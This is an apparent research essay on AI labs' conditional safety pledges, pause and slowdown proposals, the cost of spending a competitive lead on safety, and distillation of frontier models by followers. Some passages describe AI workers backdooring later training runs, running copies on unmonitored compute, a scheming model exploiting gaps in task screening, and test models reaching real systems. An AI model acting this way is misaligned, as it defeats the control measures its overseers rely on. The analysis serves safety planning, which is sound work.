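In April, Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and its postponed pretraining run appears to be an example. In his November essay, Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That statement, as quoted by WPXI, includes no condition about rivals, but Anthropic's policy contains no matching commitment.

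Anthropic also has a procedure for marginal risk arguments, which hold that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar dangers. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation.

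Rivals' conduct also affects the size of the capability penalty. For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop the most capable attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not have to protect their model parameters from one another to the same standard. A common rule could therefore reduce the capability penalty for the same level of safety.

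People disagree about how much of its commitments Anthropic gave up in February. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic gave the impression it had bound itself. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the rewrite as abandoning real commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. On Karnofsky's account, there was always a limit to how much capability Anthropic would give up for safety, but most readers didn't know it.

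### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy a model that reaches its High capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches the higher Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. But OpenAI announced in April 2025 that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

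Under this clause, a rival's release of a dangerous system can free OpenAI from its promise even if the rival is a year behind. A rival that trains such a system but uses it only internally does not trigger the clause. Open-weight models are the most likely trigger, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. In July, the best of them trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so OpenAI's strictest promises on cyber capabilities might last only about that long after its own model became dangerous.

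The four conditions limit how far OpenAI could then relax, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them, and it could easily stay more protective than a rival with almost no safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because of how it handles the level of assurance. The critique also notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities, and that only the cyber category triggered safeguards against misalignment. A model could therefore become much better at scheming without triggering any safeguard in the framework, as long as its cyber skills stayed below the threshold.

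OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The new version may change the competitor clause, which matters more now that OpenAI has a Critical model, because loosening the rules at that level would affect training as well as sales.

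Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company said its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It did not specify a lead or how many developers would have to refuse.

Meta wrote in 2025 that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not reduce the danger. That sentence makes no exception based on what rivals do. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted it in an August 2026 letter asking the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to keep their word and pause. He also quoted Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause, which Anthropic had replaced six months before the letter. The letter is reproduced in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

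### The July letter and the White House Accord

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026, rests on the claim that competition stops any company from slowing down alone. According to Zvi, it asks for the ability to slow development later if necessary. It does not ask for an immediate pause. Dean Ball, who signed it, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's.

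Samuel Hammond, whom Zvi quotes, writes that the American companies closest to automating AI research feel locked into a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would do better if everyone slowed down. Hammond proposes an industry consortium that could share safety practices, pay for independent testing and enforce coordinated delays. It would have narrow exemptions from competition law, because rivals who agree to delay their products may otherwise break the law.

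Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit reports in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and that Trump called it "morally binding".

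None of these duties, which include appointing an auditor and setting up a committee, limits how fast a company may develop AI or how capable its models may become. The outside auditors could still be useful, because Anthropic's second commitment requires strong evidence about competitors' safeguards, which few other parties could provide. But the accord does not cover Chinese developers, and a careless one near the frontier would also release Anthropic from that commitment.

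### Pachocki's common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist went further on 22 November. Pachocki proposed that developers commit not to cross common limits on capability until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm is

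log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

where N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a test text and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A better model has a lower score. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures, which come from its own internal code. The last column assumes natural logarithms and shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the correct token.

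| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

A fixed limit would set the leader back the most. If the leader reaches the limit two months before its closest rival and six months before the monitoring milestone is met, it waits six months, the rival waits four, and they start again level. Compared with that rival, the leader loses its whole lead or the length of its wait, whichever is shorter. A Chinese developer that started seven months behind the leader and ignored the limit would be only one month behind when the wait ended. A waiting period would spread the burden more evenly, because it would slow every company that uses its own models for research.

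Developers would also have to agree on the measurement. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) objects that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one uses 100 tokens and scores 0.91 while the other uses 130, the second scores 0.70 and would appear to have reached the danger range with no more ability than GPT-4. Measuring per character would remove this distortion, but developers would still have to test on the same text, and their training data differ.

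A more serious weakness is that perplexity reflects only pretraining. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all the progress between them came from reinforcement learning and other later training. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning raises capability without lowering perplexity, and also proposes "other measurements".

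Sam Altman backed the proposal and linked it to the accord, in which he said companies had agreed to establish standards. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The Vanguard USA found no account of any other developer agreeing.

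Amodei prefers limits set by law. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that independent testers examine the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and that the government be able to block their deployment. By November he also wanted the law to block the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds without better safety and security. A law could bind companies that would never sign a voluntary limit, at least within the country that passes it.

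### Keeping careful developers in the race, or letting everyone wait

The main argument for conditional promises is that companies may keep them. Anthropic had an unconditional promise for more than two years and dropped it when competition increased, before it had to make the full sacrifice the promise required. A promise that ends at a stated point is less admirable but may last longer. A developer that stays near the frontier can also study the most dangerous models and show rivals that they can use safeguards and remain competitive. Anthropic calls this strategy a race to the top. Zvi objects that Anthropic also draws others into the race to superintelligence, and that it could set a good example from second place.

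The argument against conditional pledges is that every developer can wait for the others. Tech Trenches called an earlier Anthropic offer to slow down "a pledge that never has to be kept", because it required all of Anthropic's competitors to slow down too and at least one would always refuse. This argument is strongest when no developer has acted yet. If two developers each promise to adopt a costly safeguard once they have strong evidence that the other has done so, both can keep their promises forever without adopting it.

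Whether safeguards are in place from the start therefore matters as much as the condition for changing them. OpenAI's clause starts with safeguards in place and allows the company to relax them if a rival behaves badly. Anthropic's second commitment adds an extra obligation only once rivals have behaved well. Two careful developers with OpenAI's kind of clause would both keep their safeguards, while two with Anthropic's kind might never go beyond the measures they take regardless. However, under OpenAI's kind of clause, a single reckless release can lead developers to relax their safeguards, and many developers could now make one.

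The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejects the premise that companies face a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that the situation became so dangerous in 2026 that a developer should stop even if its rivals continue, and that when one company stops, it becomes easier for the others to stop. This matches the highest range of danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where slowing down is worthwhile even if rivals do not. Irving says his conclusion depends on how dangerous the situation is. Zvi did not agree that the danger had reached that point, but wrote in August that he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

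## How much of its lead should a careful developer spend, and when?

Developers' policies describe when they may stop holding back, but not when holding back would do the most good. A developer can use each month of its lead only once, so one that is only about two months ahead of its closest rival has to choose when to hold back.

### The cost of safety at each level of capability

People talk about AI safety in two ways that seem to conflict. Some hope to solve alignment, after which nobody would have to keep paying for it. Others expect a tax, meaning a share of resources that goes to safety forever. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt reconciled the two with safety tax functions, which let the tax change as a technology becomes more capable. Let C be everything developers have invested in the technology's capabilities so far, and let S(C) be the total safety investment that keeps it safe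 at that point. Both use the same unit, such as dollars or months of researchers' time. Then

tax(C) = S(C) / C

For some problems, S stops growing. Once engineers had error-correcting codes, they could send signals over noisy lines with little extra effort, so the tax fell towards zero. In computer security, S keeps growing because each advance in computing gives attackers new openings. Most technologies probably fall in between. They have one large problem to solve and a smaller amount of safety work that never ends, so their tax rises to a peak and then settles at a lower level.

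The peak level of spending that safety requires matters more than the average. A developer that always spends 10 percent on safety will be safe throughout if the peak is 8 percent, but unsafe around the peak if it is 50 percent. In Jensen and colleagues' race model, by contrast, safety only gets harder as systems improve, so there is no peak to get past.

Safety is also a matter of degree, so each level of risk has its own curve. One curve might show the tax that holds the risk at 10 percent as capability grows, and a higher one the tax that holds it at 1 percent. Where people understand a problem well, the curves are close together, because a small increase in the tax, for extra backups, makes the system much safer. Where nobody knows how hard the problem is, the curves are far apart, and the developer can't tell in advance how much of its lead to save.

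Cotton-Barratt guesses that the peak for AI will come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, though nobody has measured S(C) for AI. If he is right, every delay so far has come well before the peak.

### Spending the lead too early

Suppose a developer is six months ahead. To keep its risk at the level it accepts, it has to delay by one month before the peak, four months at the peak and one month after it, using up its whole lead. If it instead delays by three months before the peak, perhaps because one of its models has misbehaved and the public is alarmed, it reaches the peak with three months of lead left but still needs five.

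The two extra months may not be a complete loss, since some of the research from that time will still be useful later. If c is the value of an early month of safety work compared with a month at the peak,

shortfall = (months still needed) − (months left) − c × (extra months spent early)

If c is 0.25, the developer is 5 − 3 − 0.5 = 1.5 months short when the danger is greatest. If c is 1, there is no shortfall and the timing doesn't matter. If c is greater than 1, the developer was right to start early.

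Most disagreements about when to slow down are about c. Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little implies that c was close to zero then. The AI Futures Project also favors late delays. Its researchers argue that moving too fast is more dangerous late in the takeoff, and that a month is worth more then because the AI systems can do much of the safety research themselves. They are therefore lukewarm about their own proposals for a fixed limit on research compute or on the age of research models, since most of the time gained would come while models were still fairly weak.

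They would start slowing down sharply at about the point where a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Their median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030.

The same researchers also give reasons to start earlier. If a developer's security is weak, a rival may steal whatever it builds, so the developer could end up with a longer lead by moving slowly while it improves security. A developer that waits for the right moment may also miss it, because governments change their minds and people may still be arguing about whether AI has reached the milestone when it passes a more dangerous one. Companies and auditors also need practice. Members of the project disagree about whether an aggressive slowdown should begin now, but all want a moderate trial.

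Anthropic's postponed pretraining run is a trial of about that size, because it barely delays dangerous capabilities and so bought very little safety time.

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, proposed a similar order of spending for an imaginary careful developer he calls Magma. In his plan, until AI meaningfully speeds up AI research, Magma should scale up its models aggressively and put most of its safety resources into preparing for later dangers instead of reducing the risks of its current models. That preparation is mostly warning others about the risks, getting ready to have AI systems do safety research, and building extremely strong security. Later, Magma can aim to build AI that replaces its human safety researchers, to secure a long pause coordinated among developers, or, if neither works, to destroy itself as a competitor.

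By Clymer's logic, a lead is worth having mainly because the developer can spend it later. The weakness of this argument is that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is saving its lead or never intends to spend it. METR's finding that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace also suggests that at least one company is running out of time to prepare.

A developer should probably keep some of its lead even at the peak. Estimates of how far a rival trails can differ by several months, as they did for GLM-5.2, so a developer that spends its entire estimated lead may already be behind. If it plans to hand safety research to AI systems it has checked, those systems will also need time to do that work.

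### Plans that name an amount

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), Ryan Greenblatt orders his plans by how much political will each requires. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months for safety work, then hands over to AI systems quickly and perhaps clumsily. Under Plan D, hardly anyone in charge is willing to slow down, and a small team inside the company does what it can with limited compute. He adds a Plan E, in which there is almost no dedicated effort.

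He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. He still recommended working mainly on Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important.

Greenblatt also co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* uses the same letters for slightly different plans, and Lifland estimated how each would go if the United States attempted it from early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's summary, reports Lifland's figures (Hamamoto, 2026). In the table, takeoff means the time from AI that fully automates coding to AI that could take over.

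| Plan | Who holds back | Time for safety, Greenblatt | Length of takeoff, Lifland | Chance of AI takeover, Lifland | Chance that the plan happens, five authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | US and China, with verification | 10 years | about 6 years | 28% | 3 to 15% |
| B | US, which in *AI 2040* also sabotages China | 1 to 3 years | about 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8 to 15% |
| C+ | US companies under domestic regulation | no such plan | about 1.5 years | 55% | 8 to 25% |
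| C | the leading company alone | 2 to 9 months | about 1.1 years | 60% | 10 to 20% |
| D | nobody, apart from a little safety work | no delay | about 1 year | 75% | 25 to 50% |

Lifland says he is very unsure of the exact numbers and is confident only that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. All five authors who gave odds thought Plan D was the most likely.

The table makes the first month of delay look far more valuable than later ones. Going from Plan D to Plan C lengthens takeoff by only about five weeks but lowers the chance of takeover by 15 points. Going from C to C+ adds nearly five months and lowers it by another 5 points. That pattern fits diminishing returns, but a company willing to delay at all would presumably also spend more on safety and listen more to its safety staff, so the five extra weeks can't account for all 15 points.

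Plan A has the same problem on a larger scale. Its takeoff is six times as long as Plan D's, but it also gets a million researcher-years of safety work, 5,000 times Plan D's 200.

Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, both worked on *AI 2040*, and they disagree far more about how dangerous the situation is than about how many percentage points of risk a lead can remove. Hamamoto reports that Greenblatt puts the chance of takeover at about 45 percent under Plan D and 20 percent under Plan C, while Kokotajlo puts it at 90 and roughly 70 percent. Spending part of the lead therefore lowers the risk by 25 points in Greenblatt's estimate and 20 in Kokotajlo's, although the estimates for the two plans may not rest on identical assumptions. That is more than half of the danger Greenblatt sees, but less than a quarter of the danger Kokotajlo sees. A developer that shares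 Kokotajlo's view has a strong reason to spend its whole lead and an even stronger one to look for a plan that doesn't depend on a lead.

All these figures are considered guesses by a few people who know each other's work. They show what a plan's supporters think a month is worth, but not whether the supporters are right.

### The eighteen-month example

The AI Futures Project gives a more detailed hypothetical example in its proposals for American regulation. In it, outside assessors judge that, at full speed, AI would go from fully automating coding to beating top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They think a law requiring each company to show that its risk stayed below a limit would reduce the chance of takeover to about 40 percent, and that the United States could still stay ahead of China.

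The project then divides the 40 percent among three companies and gets a limit of roughly 1 percent per company per month. The formula behind such a limit is

total risk = 1 − (1 − q)^(N × T)

where q is each company's monthly risk, N is the number of companies and T is the number of months. With three companies and 18 months, a q of 1 percent gives a total of 42 percent. At full speed, q would be about 2.5 percent.

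The calculation works only if takeoff still lasts 18 months, but companies that slow down to meet the limit will take longer. Over 30 months, a limit of 1 percent gives a total risk of 60 percent, much closer to the full-speed figure. Keeping the total at 40 percent would require a limit just under 0.6 percent. Delay therefore lowers the total only if the company uses it to make each month safe enough to more than offset the extra months. The project expects early months to be less dangerous than late ones, so it would allow a higher maximum in the worst months.

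The project calls even the 1 percent limit "enormously high". By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

The project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. It concludes that domestic rules could provide a year or so of extra time at most.

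One of its proposals would use up most of that. Companies would spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish, leaving 5 percent for improving capabilities. The project assumes the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent would, for an effective total of 10 percent. In Gan's formula, cutting the research share from 50 percent to 10 percent lengthens an 18-month takeoff to 28 months. The delay of about 10 months is longer than the four-to-eight-month lead but shorter than the year that China would need after a complete American stop.

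Kokotajlo asked for a cut of the same size when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo said that leading companies spend about half their compute on AI research and that reducing this to something like 10 percent would slow the race significantly. A company that did this alone would face a closer rival. Ten months is several times as long as any recent lead of one top American developer over another.

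The difference between 10 months and two months is the main reason plans for a whole country look so much safer than plans for one company. The company would have to improve safety by some means other than taking more time.

### Reserving the expensive system for dangerous tasks

The calculations so far assume that a developer pays the penalty on everything its models do. It could instead keep a costly, safer system for the few tasks where an error or sabotage would be catastrophic, which may be under 1 percent of the total, and use its ordinary model for the rest. The safer system might be the same model with several others checking every step, or a different model whose reasoning is easier to follow. If a share f of the compute goes to dangerous tasks and the safer system needs m times as much compute for each of them, then

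blended overhead = f × (m − 1)

The last column of the table shows how long cheaper chips would take to offset the overhead, using Epoch AI's rate of 1.49 times a year.

| Share of work on the safer system | Compute it needs per task | Blended overhead | Months to offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 times as much | 9% | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 100 times as much | 9.9% | 2.8 |
| 5% | 10 times as much | 45% | 11 |
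| 1% | 100 times as much | 99% | 21 |
| all of it | 10 times as much | 900% | 69 |

A safety measure that would ruin a company if it covered every task can be affordable if it covers only the risky ones. Many organizations already restrict risky actions this way, and few let every employee move money out of the bank account. Anthropic's second generation of misuse classifiers sends only suspicious exchanges to a compute-heavy check, which shows that this approach can keep costs manageable in practice.

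Using a safer, more expensive system only for dangerous tasks requires recognizing those tasks in advance, which is hard to do when they are rare without also flagging many harmless ones. Suppose one task in a thousand is dangerous, and a screening program catches 95 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. About 1.1 percent of all tasks would then go to the safer system, and nine in ten of them would be harmless. If that system costs a hundred times as much to run, it would add 108 percent to the total cost, compared with 9.9 percent if the screening were perfect.

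Real screening can do much worse than this in sensitive fields, as Fable 5's many refusals on the science test GPQA showed.

Missed tasks are the more serious problem. If the danger comes from honest mistakes, catching 95 percent of the dangerous tasks removes up to 95 percent of the risk. But a scheming model can choose where to cause harm, and it would wait for a task that the screen misses. The developer might also fail to recognize that a task is dangerous. Anthropic's models reached real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be sealed off, so a rule that exempted work inside a test environment would have exempted those sessions.

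A sounder approach is to limit what the ordinary model can do. If only the safer system has permission to start a large training run, copy the model's parameters or change the monitoring software, the developer doesn't have to guess which requests are risky. This replaces the screening problem with a computer security problem, which is still difficult but more familiar.

The 1 percent figure is least convincing for AI research. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast on AI risk, Greenblatt guessed very roughly that OpenAI used a quarter of its compute for serving customers, half for experiments and a quarter for big training runs. He thought that if AI did the company's research, running the AI workers might take a fifth of the compute. These guesses are old, since models could manage tasks of only about an hour and a half at the time of the interview.

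A tenfold cost for dangerous tasks would add 180 percent to the company's compute bill if every task those AI workers did counted as dangerous, but only 1.8 percent if 1 percent of their tasks did.

Greenblatt's fears for that period support the larger number. He describes AI workers that plant a backdoor in later training runs to make the next model loyal to them instead of the company, or that run copies of themselves on unmonitored compute. The company might not know which code had run. Such a plan could consist of many small edits that each look routine. The developer can reduce the number of dangerous steps by having a trusted system review everything that enters the final training run, but that review has to catch sabotage by a model that may write better code than the reviewer.

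Concentrating the penalty on dangerous tasks helps least when the danger comes from how the developer trained the model. Legible reasoning, training without grading the chain of thought, and rewards that depend only on the next step all shape the whole model, so a developer can't apply them to just 1 percent of it. The developer would have to train a second model with the safer method and use it for the dangerous tasks.

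Suppose the developer gives the second, safer model a tenth of its training compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the main model falls behind by only half a month, but the safer model is about ten months behind the frontier. If the safer method also needs ten times as much compute, as in the AI Futures Project's example of a safer but less efficient algorithm, the safer model is 20 months behind. It is uncertain whether a model that old can do the dangerous work. It could probably approve or refuse access requests, but designing the next frontier model would be much harder, and that is the task the developer most wants to protect.

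The ordinary model would still do 99 percent of the work. If training had made it a schemer, keeping it away from the most dangerous actions would not change that, and the developer's safety would depend on how well its permissions restricted it.

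## How much do open-weight and foreign developers depend on the leader?

Every plan for using a lead for safety work depends on a guess about what the followers will do in the meantime. The calculations so far are mostly based on the assumption that followers continue at their own pace, but a delay by the leader would also slow those who copy it.

The AI Futures Project defends regulating American companies even if China does nothing. It argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to distill and worse algorithms and models to steal.

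How much followers rely on the leader depends on how they catch up. They can train on the leader's answers, read its papers, hire its staff, steal its parameters or algorithms, or learn from its success that a method works. They also have their own chips and researchers, and can continue their own work whatever the leader does. Most of the evidence concerns Chinese companies, which also make most of the strongest open-weight models.

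### Copying from the leader's public models

A developer that distills a rival's model sends it many requests, saves the answers and trains its own model on them. The rival model's written reasoning is the most valuable part, so American companies hide or summarize it, and distillers look for ways to get it anyway. One lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, then used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

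Anthropic made its first detailed accusation in February 2026, saying in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gave much larger numbers. The table takes its figures from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) and divides each by the number of days it covers.

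| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The daily averages are only roughly comparable, since Anthropic may have counted some companies' exchanges during their busiest weeks. According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude to help with research on model architecture and to build training environments, so it was getting research help as well as training data from the exchanges.

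The US government made similar accusations. A White House memo in April described "industrial-scale" campaigns, and in September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies. The agencies claimed that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop.

China rejects the accusations. Its embassy called the April claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reports, and its Ministry of Commerce called the September ones "groundless and legally unsound". Moonshot said its Kimi K3 model had improved because of original changes to its architecture. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the Global Times that distillation was a common technique and called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's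 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

Anthropic is a competitor that gains if governments act on its counts, and nobody outside the company has checked the logs. But there is independent evidence of the practice. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models train on answers from ChatGPT and other American models, according to GSMinfo's *Ограничения США и защита OpenAI и Anthropic затормозили разработку ИИ-моделей в Китае*.

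None of these numbers shows how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. EconoTimes points out that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in Chinese AI. SCSP, an American think tank that wants tougher protection, concedes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) that benchmarks can't separate Chinese companies' own progress from copied progress.

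### What happened when copying got harder

On 12 October, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the data that distillers collect from Claude by 90 to 99 percent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Distillers may still get enough to benefit, since Anthropic's own research found that a developer can gain a lot from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A 90 percent cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still leave about 15 million, almost as many as the three companies accused in February had collected together.

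Even so, the loss seems to have slowed the followers. According to unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, the safeguards had become more effective, which slowed Moonshot and was part of the reason Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). This is the closest thing to an experiment on how much followers depend on the leader, but the safeguards were not the only cause, because Washington also restricted Chinese companies' access to chips in November.

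The followers also found other models to copy. Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models, and unnamed sources told The Information that Moonshot and DeepSeek turned to GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defenses. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* says that no public technical evidence confirms the report about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had disclosed on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and it linked the core group to Moonshot.

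Distilling an older model can still be useful. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to distill cyber skills from Claude Fable 5, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an earlier Claude model and another company's model. A US government testing center later rated the resulting model, GLM-5.3, the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks so far, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*.

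The effect on distillers therefore depends on how the leader slows down. If it postpones training but keeps selling its best model, they can keep distilling that model. If it withholds a finished model, they can't distill the newest one. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. Followers do want the newest models. SCSP notes that MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

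Safeguards weaken copying without slowing the leader's research, though they cost it some revenue. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue from distillers and that its filters block fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. It expects distillers to keep finding ways around its defenses and expects to keep updating them in response. It has not yet faced a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get past the new defenses.

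ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may be following the leading developers without distilling their models. It banned distillation because TikTok's troubles in America had shown it the political risk, according to Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site. If it did ban distillation, comparing its progress with that of its Chinese rivals would be one of the better tests of how much distillation contributes. The commentary also warns that a blanket ban deprives a company of one way to catch up.

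### Papers, staff, theft and proof that something works

Leaders and followers learn from each other's published research, and a slowdown can delay new results but can't take back what followers have already read. China also produces much of this research. In a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States, according to EconoTimes. Conference papers aren't the same as frontier models, but these figures aren't evidence that Chinese researchers mainly wait for American ones.

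Some ways of slowing down would even give followers more research to learn from. The AI Futures Project, for example, proposes that American companies publish their safety research. It is more wary of publishing all American AI research unless China agrees to do the same, though it says the choice depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

Researchers who change employers take their old company's unpublished methods with them. A slower leader has fewer new methods for them to take, but its existing ones could still help a company seven months behind.

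Theft could have the largest effect. A rival that stole the parameters of the leader's newest model would have that model's abilities almost at once, while one that stole only the algorithms would still have to pay for its own training run. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a nation-state, and Anthropic cited the need to protect its parameters as a reason for its delay. But the project doesn't cite a case of a Chinese company catching up by theft, so this part of its claim rests on judgment about security.

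The leader also shows others which methods are worth trying. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, the following January. On SCSP's approximate reading of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. R1 may have arrived quickly because followers move fast once they know a method works, but distillation and DeepSeek's own skill explain it just as well. If the leader slows down, it will show that fewer new methods work, but followers can keep using the methods it has already demonstrated.

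### Their own chips and research

No Chinese model has topped Epoch AI's index since 2023, so no Chinese follower has been the first to reach a new level of overall ability in that time. A follower may still be the first to develop a technique. Z.ai says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If the company's claim holds up, a leader's slowdown would do nothing to stop that kind of progress.

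Access to chips limits the followers more clearly. Amodei calls American export controls a major contributor to the American lead. The total compute available to Chinese developers is hard to establish because some of it is in rented data centers abroad. The American rule that took effect on 19 November requires a license when Chinese companies use overseas computing power above the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and it gives existing operators 90 days to get one.

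Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that losing all overseas access could stretch its usual six months between major releases to 12 or more, and that capacity inside China couldn't fill the gap. If releases took 12 months and each brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half speed and fall about six months further behind every year, so half a year without access would offset a three-month delay by the leader.

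Not every follower is so exposed. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article estimates that Chinese models' lag could grow from three to six months now to as much as nine months, but doesn't show how it arrived at nine. It also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. That gap of 18 points is up from nine in June, but the index has since changed its method in a way that lowered Chinese models' scores.

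Followers' own chips and research depend on American policy but not on how fast the leader moves, so the US government could slow American companies and tighten chip controls at the same time.

### A three-month delay, with and without copying

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead of a follower that normally progresses at the same speed, and the leader then stops improving its models for three months.

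If the follower copies nothing, it makes three months of progress while the leader makes none. The lead falls from seven months to four and stays there, so the delay removes 43 percent of the original lead.

If the follower gets half of its progress by copying, and that half stops as soon as the leader stops, the follower advances only 1.5 months. The lead falls to 5.5 months, a loss of 21 percent.

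The second result is too favorable to the leader, because its existing models and methods don't disappear during the pause. A more realistic assumption is that copying gets harder as the follower runs out of things to copy:

follower's pace = 0.5 + 0.5 × (current lead / 7)

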